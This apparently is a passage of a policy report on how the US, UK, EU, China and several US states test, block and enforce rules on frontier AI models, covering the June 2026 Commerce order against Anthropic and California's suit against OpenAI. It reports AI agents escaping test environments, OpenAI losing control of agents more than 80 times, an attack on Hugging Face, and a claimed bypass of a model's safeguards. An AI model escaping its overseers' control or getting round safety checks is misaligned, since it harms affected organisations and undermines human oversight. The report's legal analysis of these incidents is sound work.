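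Even so, British officials have not asked for a legal power. On 22 September the prime minister promised to work towards standards for the secure development of the most capable systems. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the day after the *Telegraph*'s report, says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

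A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in the United Kingdom. This would give the institute a right that informal pressure from the American government could not remove. But a developer could respond by launching later in Britain, and the American government could try to forbid the transfer under its own law. The institute's access may be better protected by the tests' usefulness to developers, who can use the results to repair their safeguards, than by a law.

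### What the EU can demand

The European Union relies first on developers' reports and then on compulsory access. Developers that sign the Code of Practice must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time they put a model with systemic risk on the market. The report describes the model and the developer's tests and safeguards, explains why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable, and includes any available reports from outside evaluators. A developer acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days after release.

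Officials may therefore still not have the full report three weeks after the public starts using the model. Developers that have not signed the code can show compliance in other ways, but the AI Act requires them to keep technical documentation and hand it over on request.

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives. It can do this either when the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether it is obeying the law, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the EU's scientific panel. The office can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including the source code, and a developer that refuses risks a fine. The office can also appoint independent experts to run the tests.

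The EU can require developers to give it access to a model, a power that neither the United States nor Britain has. But the AI Act does not clearly let European officials examine a model before the developer puts it on the market, so the power is better suited to investigating models already on sale. American officials can get up to 30 days with a model before its first outside users do, but only if the developer agrees. The European Commission has been able to enforce its powers only since 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how quickly it would use them or whether it has enough skilled testers.

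### Whether any government can block a release

China can block a public generative AI service before launch by refusing the filing it needs. The EU can act only once a model is on the market. In the United States, no federal law gives officials a general power to approve or block new models, but the Commerce Department took two models offline in June 2026.

On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Two weeks later, the department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). It lifted all the controls on 30 June.

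The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic said the method was narrow and exposed only minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

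The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect without public consultation, and officials had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls their use against AI models unprecedented.

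American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But the person has to receive the technology, and someone who uses a model over the internet never receives its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it. The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. However, the rules on foreign nationals inside the country exclude ordinary software in its compiled form, even though a skilled person can reverse-engineer the original code from it.

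The letter cited a regulation about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but its controls applied to people of every foreign nationality. Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay, written with the text available, calls it "novel and uncertain", which seems the better judgement. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted that existing law already covered it. At least one customer sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on the legal basis.

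R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only with physical chokepoints, such as ports where officials can inspect goods. But in this case the order worked within hours because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. The objection is much stronger for open-weight models, because no company can switch off copies people have already downloaded.

The June order also makes the voluntary framework look less voluntary. Developers deciding whether to submit their next model know that the government shut down a competitor's models with one letter, and they may cooperate partly because they don't want to risk the consequences of refusing. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. That claim goes beyond the public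 evidence, because nobody has shown that the framework has stopped a release.

A clear statute would be better than one-off letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* warns that, without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no option but private directives. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable. He also wanted protection against political favouritism, which Anthropic's own experience shows is needed.

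A bipartisan House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles in October that include a federal testing role (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). She could have much more influence over the result once Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

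| Government | Access before release | Can it demand access? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before trusted partners | No | No general power; export controls are legally doubtful |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary | No | No |
| European Union | Model report due by release for developers that sign the code | Yes, but not clearly before release | Only after the model reaches the market |
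| China | Filing and possible official tests | Yes, in practice | Yes, for public generative AI services |

### Delay, theft, favouritism and endorsement

How much a delay harms a developer depends on how often it releases models and whether it can do other work during the review. A developer that released a covered model every 60 days would have one under federal review half the time. If officials test the model while the developer finishes its own checks, the review may delay the launch very little. The limits on staff access could do more harm, because developers use their newest models to write code and run experiments. Delay can also improve security if officials use the time to help software makers fix flaws the model has found. However, hospitals and utilities would have to wait longer to use the model for their own defence.

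The risk of theft grows with each copy of a model and each person who can use it, so involving officials from several agencies increases that risk. Government testers could instead connect to the developer's own servers, but they would have to trust the developer to give them the right version.

Favouritism is harder to prevent while the rules are secret. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) quotes critics who warn that the government may be giving some companies a head start. The choice of trusted partners can also favour some companies, because a bank that gets a powerful model weeks ahead of its competitors can repair its systems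 first.

The government's treatment of Anthropic explains the suspicion of favouritism, though there is no proof that officials have favoured anyone. The Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to impose similar export controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A regional hospital network could then apply because it runs critical infrastructure, and could object if officials rejected it without a reason based on the criteria.

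The American framework also makes it easy for customers to mistake a government test for an endorsement, because they can learn that officials tested a model but not what the tests covered or found. A model could do well on a classified cyber benchmark and still give dangerous advice about pathogens. Officials could reduce the confusion by publishing a short statement with each release, listing the version they tested, the risks they examined and the number of days they had. This would reveal nothing about the classified benchmark, and it would stop a company from presenting two weeks of hacking tests as federal certification that its model is safe.

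## Enforcement, overlapping jurisdictions and constitutional limits

To enforce a compulsory duty, a government has to find out when a developer breaks it and have some way to respond. Officials can easily tell when a developer refuses access, because they know what they asked for. They can also spot an unregistered developer fairly easily if it sells a well-known model, by comparing the register with the models on the market. Unreported incidents are the hardest to find because the company may hold the only records.

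### Finding a missing report

Officials often depend on tips. New York will accept incident reports from the public, and in September the state attorney general's office publicised a portal for tech workers who know about dangerous and possibly illegal AI development, according to Spangler. Victims can also report problems. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

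A tip rarely proves a violation, so investigators also need the company's documents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. His complaint says the company answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. During the inquiry, the company did tell the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

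A company can resist a subpoena until a court orders it to comply. The European Commission is in a stronger position because it can fine a developer for withholding information or access, without first proving that the developer broke another rule.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main ways to investigate | Attorney general's subpoenas | Attorney general's subpoenas; review of filings by DIGIT | Attorney general; annual independent audits from 2028 | Demands for documents, information and access to the model |
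| Who can seek the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Missing disclosure statement | No such duty | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day | No such duty |

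California and New York require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but their penalty clauses apply only to large ones (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Business and Professions Code*, 2026; New York State Senate, *Violations*, 2026). A start-up with billions in investment but little revenue could hide an incident without risking either state's fine. The attorneys general would have to use a more general law against the company.

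### What the fines would cost

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue hides three incidents that it had to report in all three states. If courts treat each one as a separate violation and impose the maximum, the developer pays:

California: 3 x $1 million = $3 million

New York: $1 million + $3 million + $3 million = $7 million

Illinois: $1 million + $3 million + $3 million = $7 million

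The total of $17 million is 0.085% of the company's annual revenue, or about seven and a half hours of revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million, 35 times as much. In New York, daily penalties for a full year without a disclosure statement would total $365,000, or about ten minutes of revenue. For a company that had just passed the $500 million threshold, $17 million would be 3.4% of revenue.

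Legislators had considered much larger fines. California cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million before passing SB 53. New York's amendment reduced its limits from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). Under New York's original limits, the three hidden incidents could have led to $70 million in fines, still only 0.35% of the larger company's revenue.

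An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, could hurt far more. A 30-day suspension of a product that brings in a quarter of the company's $20 billion annual revenue would cost it about $410 million in sales. New York's ban on operating without a disclosure statement could lead to such an order, because a general state law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business's repeated illegal acts. The EU can also restrict or withdraw a model. But a judge might hesitate to suspend a service that hospitals and businesses rely on, so the threat is most credible when the order is narrow, such as a ban on one kind of test.

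Reputational damage is harder to quantify. A developer may lose customers and staff after bad publicity, which also attracts other enforcers. After the Hugging Face breach, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. But reputational damage begins only when the incident becomes public, so the threat of it gives a company that expects to keep the incident secret little reason to report.

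### California's suit against OpenAI

SB 53 has been in force since January, but there appears to be no public case of a developer paying a penalty under it. When Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, the title page of the complaint listed two older state laws instead, the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance law.

The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta says OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising careful monitoring and secure test environments while failing to follow its own policies. These allegations resemble breaches of SB 53's duties to follow a published safety framework and not to mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But the Unfair Competition Law also covers false assurances about ordinary security, so the state does not have to connect every statement to a possible catastrophe.

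The older law may also lead to larger fines. Its maximum is $2,500 per violation, but a court can find many violations in one marketing campaign. In 2022 a California appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each violation of this law and a related advertising law. Bonta would still have to prove that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people, and a judge would decide how many violations to count.

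A public nuisance is an activity or condition that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for homes despite knowing the danger, and the companies later settled for $305 million. Oklahoma's highest court read nuisance law more narrowly in 2021. It threw out a $465 million opioid judgment because it did not think the law covered the sale of a lawful product.

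The case against OpenAI avoids part of that problem because it concerns the company's own tests, not a product that other people misused. The state will have difficulty showing that enough people were affected, since the known victims are a small group of organisations. Bonta answers that future failures could endanger almost any service connected to the internet. A court may accept a serious threat as a reason to order better safeguards, but it will want evidence that the danger is continuing.

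OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (quoted in Barmann (2026), *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). This is a fair complaint about enforcement priorities but a weak legal defence. If every laboratory knew that agents could escape from tests, the attack on Hugging Face was easier to foresee. The complaint also doesn't address the claim about misleading assurances. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

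Florida also relied on general laws when it sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June over ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. The frontier laws may be most useful as a source of evidence for suits like these, since prosecutors can compare a company's conduct with the specific promises in its published safety framework.

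### The new enforcers and their staff

In New York, DIGIT handles registration and incident reports, and the attorney general's new AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit will bring cases. Attorney General Letitia James announced the unit on 17 November and chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, to lead it. EconoTimes reported that hiring was under way. The unit cannot enforce the RAISE Act until 1 January.

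The available staff numbers are small. DIGIT had one full-time hire in late September. California's complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, and those lawyers may also have other cases. ASSET appears to have no published headcount or budget. Developers will pay DIGIT's costs, but the statute describes those payments as covering the department's administrative work, so James will probably have to fund the lawsuits from her office's budget.

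The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office employed more than 125 people, but many of them work on research funding and other parts of the AI Act. The Commission gained its power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and no fine appears to have become public in the four months since. If the law required OpenAI to report the RubyGems incident, its failure to do so came before the Commission had this power. Four months without a public fine don't show whether the Commission is reluctant to act, because investigating a large company usually takes much longer.

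### Federal pre-emption

Congress could pass a law overriding the three state laws, which is called pre-emption, and it has considered doing so several times. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, 36 attorneys general from both parties opposed an attempt to put pre-emption in the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). By mid-November 2026 a broad AI bill was still before Congress, even though OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

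President Trump's December 2025 executive order created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with federal AI policy, and states that did not comply risked losing federal broadband money, according to Government Technology's *New York's New AI Law Creates Oversight Office, Standards*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the government has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. Without such a ruling or a new act of Congress, developers must obey SB 53 now and the New York and Illinois laws from January.

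The case for one national rule is that frontier models are national products. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the state laws, as written, cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, in effect every major developer in the world. The strictest state can therefore set rules for people who cannot vote there. A White House official told Spangler that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would weaken the country in its competition with other AI powers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) also describes an emerging patchwork.

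California's legislators accepted a version of this argument within the state. SB 53 stops cities and counties from adding their own rules for frontier models.

The three laws share most of their definitions, and a developer can meet all three reporting deadlines by meeting New York's, so the word "patchwork" exaggerates their differences so far. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes Illinois's law as part of an effort to create a state-led national standard. That standard will be less uniform from 2028, when only Illinois will require audits.

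Supporters of state laws also argue that states can try ideas before Congress adopts them. Singer, Bateman and colleagues think California's experience could give federal legislators evidence. But a developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so nobody can compare the safety of a model under SB 53 with that of the same model in a state that has no frontier law. Legislators can still compare administrative results, such as whether New York's 72-hour reports are more useful than California's 15-day ones, and whether Illinois's auditors find violations that prosecutors missed.

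The content of a federal law matters more than whether it overrides state laws. A national law with duties similar to the states' and a well-staffed enforcer would reduce legal costs, and officials would still receive most of the same information. A law that replaced the state duties with a voluntary scheme would leave American officials without compulsory reports of critical safety incidents, even though developers would still have to report serious incidents to the EU. Congress could avoid that gap by delaying pre-emption until the federal system was running.

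### State-licensed audits and the "RAISE Act 2.0"

New York may go further before Congress acts. A proposal known as the "RAISE Act 2.0" would add audits by state-licensed auditors. *Rulemaking authority* (New York State Senate, 2026) already lets DIGIT require more reports and publications, including information about what happened after an incident, but it does not mention audits.

In Illinois, developers will choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor that reports too many problems may lose the client. Licensing auditors could reduce that pressure if the state were willing to revoke the licences of those that overlooked obvious violations.

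Evidence from pollution control suggests that auditors' payment matters as well as their qualifications. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, but for a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants cut their emissions. The effect could differ for AI audits, which involve more judgement than measuring pollution, but New York would have good reason to assign auditors as well as license them.

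### Do compelled reports violate free speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. A developer could challenge the state laws by arguing that a required report is compelled speech, that courts should apply a strict standard to the law requiring it, and that the law fails.

The claim that these reports are speech is fairly strong, because a safety framework or risk assessment consists of statements that the developer would not otherwise have to make. Which standard courts would apply is less clear. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has been lenient towards rules that require a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells. Courts are much stricter when the government makes a company express an opinion on a contested subject.

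The closest ruling on AI concerns another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal court to suspend it, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, explains that the judge thought the law probably compelled only commercial speech, because it gave people information about products they might buy. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) stresses that this possibility fell short of the likelihood of success xAI had to show.

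xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, and Lawfare notes that AB 2013 remains in effect meanwhile. The company's opponents include a prominent free-speech organisation. In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute argues that transparency laws can weaken large companies' control over information about their AI systems.

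Two earlier rulings from the same appeals court are less encouraging for the states. In 2024 it decided that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. It also ruled against a requirement that online services assess whether they might expose children to harmful content, because the requirement made companies give opinions on a controversial question.

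By that reasoning, requiring a disclosure statement with names and addresses, or the date and a plain description of an incident, should survive a challenge. A required assessment of catastrophic risk is more vulnerable, since experts disagree about how likely those risks are. The states can reply that the reports concern the physical dangers of a company's own activities, not its views on other people's speech. The laws also let each developer choose its methods and reach its own conclusions. Preventing mass casualties is about as strong an interest as a government can claim, so the frontier laws might survive even a strict standard, but the states would have to show that the reports help prevent such harm. No court appears to have ruled on a free-speech challenge to SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

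### Can one state regulate conduct elsewhere?

Companies may also object that New York has no authority to regulate a training run in Texas. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and courts have long read this as a limit on what states can regulate themselves. The objection holds only if the law controls conduct outside the state and the Constitution forbids such control.

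New York's registration rule applies to companies that train models in Texas only if they also develop, deploy or operate a frontier model partly in New York. Similarly, an out-of-state carmaker must meet the rules of the states where it sells cars.

The Supreme Court rejected a broad version of the constitutional argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, and nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The court refused to strike down the law merely because it changed how farmers in other states worked. The decision is a helpful precedent for the frontier laws, which also treat companies from every state alike.

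But the pork law applied only to meat sold in California. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit struck down the part of a California law that made residents pay artists a royalty when they resold art in other states. A state's frontier AI law would face a similar problem if officials used it to punish a developer for a failure during a test in Texas of a model that nobody in their state could use. Companies can also argue that a law burdens national commerce far more than it helps local people. That argument would be hard to make against a law that mainly requires reports, but easier if a state blocked a model and the developer had to delay its release everywhere.

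### A foreign model that anyone can download

Suppose a company in Shenzhen with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 2 x 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. People in New York download it from a hosting website and run it on their own computers. The company has no office, employees or paying customers in the United States. New York treats publishing the weights as deployment, so its law formally requires the company to register, publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents.

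If the company ignored the law, James could sue, but a court would first have to decide whether the company had enough connection with New York to be sued there. A free download available everywhere is weaker evidence of that connection than a contract with a New York bank. If the company did not appear and James won a $1 million penalty, she would need to find company property in the United States to collect it. Courts generally refuse to collect foreign fines, and a Chinese court would probably refuse too.

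She could ask the hosting website to remove the files, but the RAISE Act puts its duties on developers, and removal would not affect copies people had already downloaded. The European Union would have a similar problem. It requires foreign developers of models with systemic risk to appoint a representative in the EU, even if their models are open. But a developer that gives its model away and has no European customers may have no reason to comply.

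Officials can at least download the weights and test the model without the developer's permission, as CAISI has done with Chinese models. They could measure its hacking ability and warn likely victims, but they would not learn whether it had escaped during tests in Shenzhen or what the company was training next.
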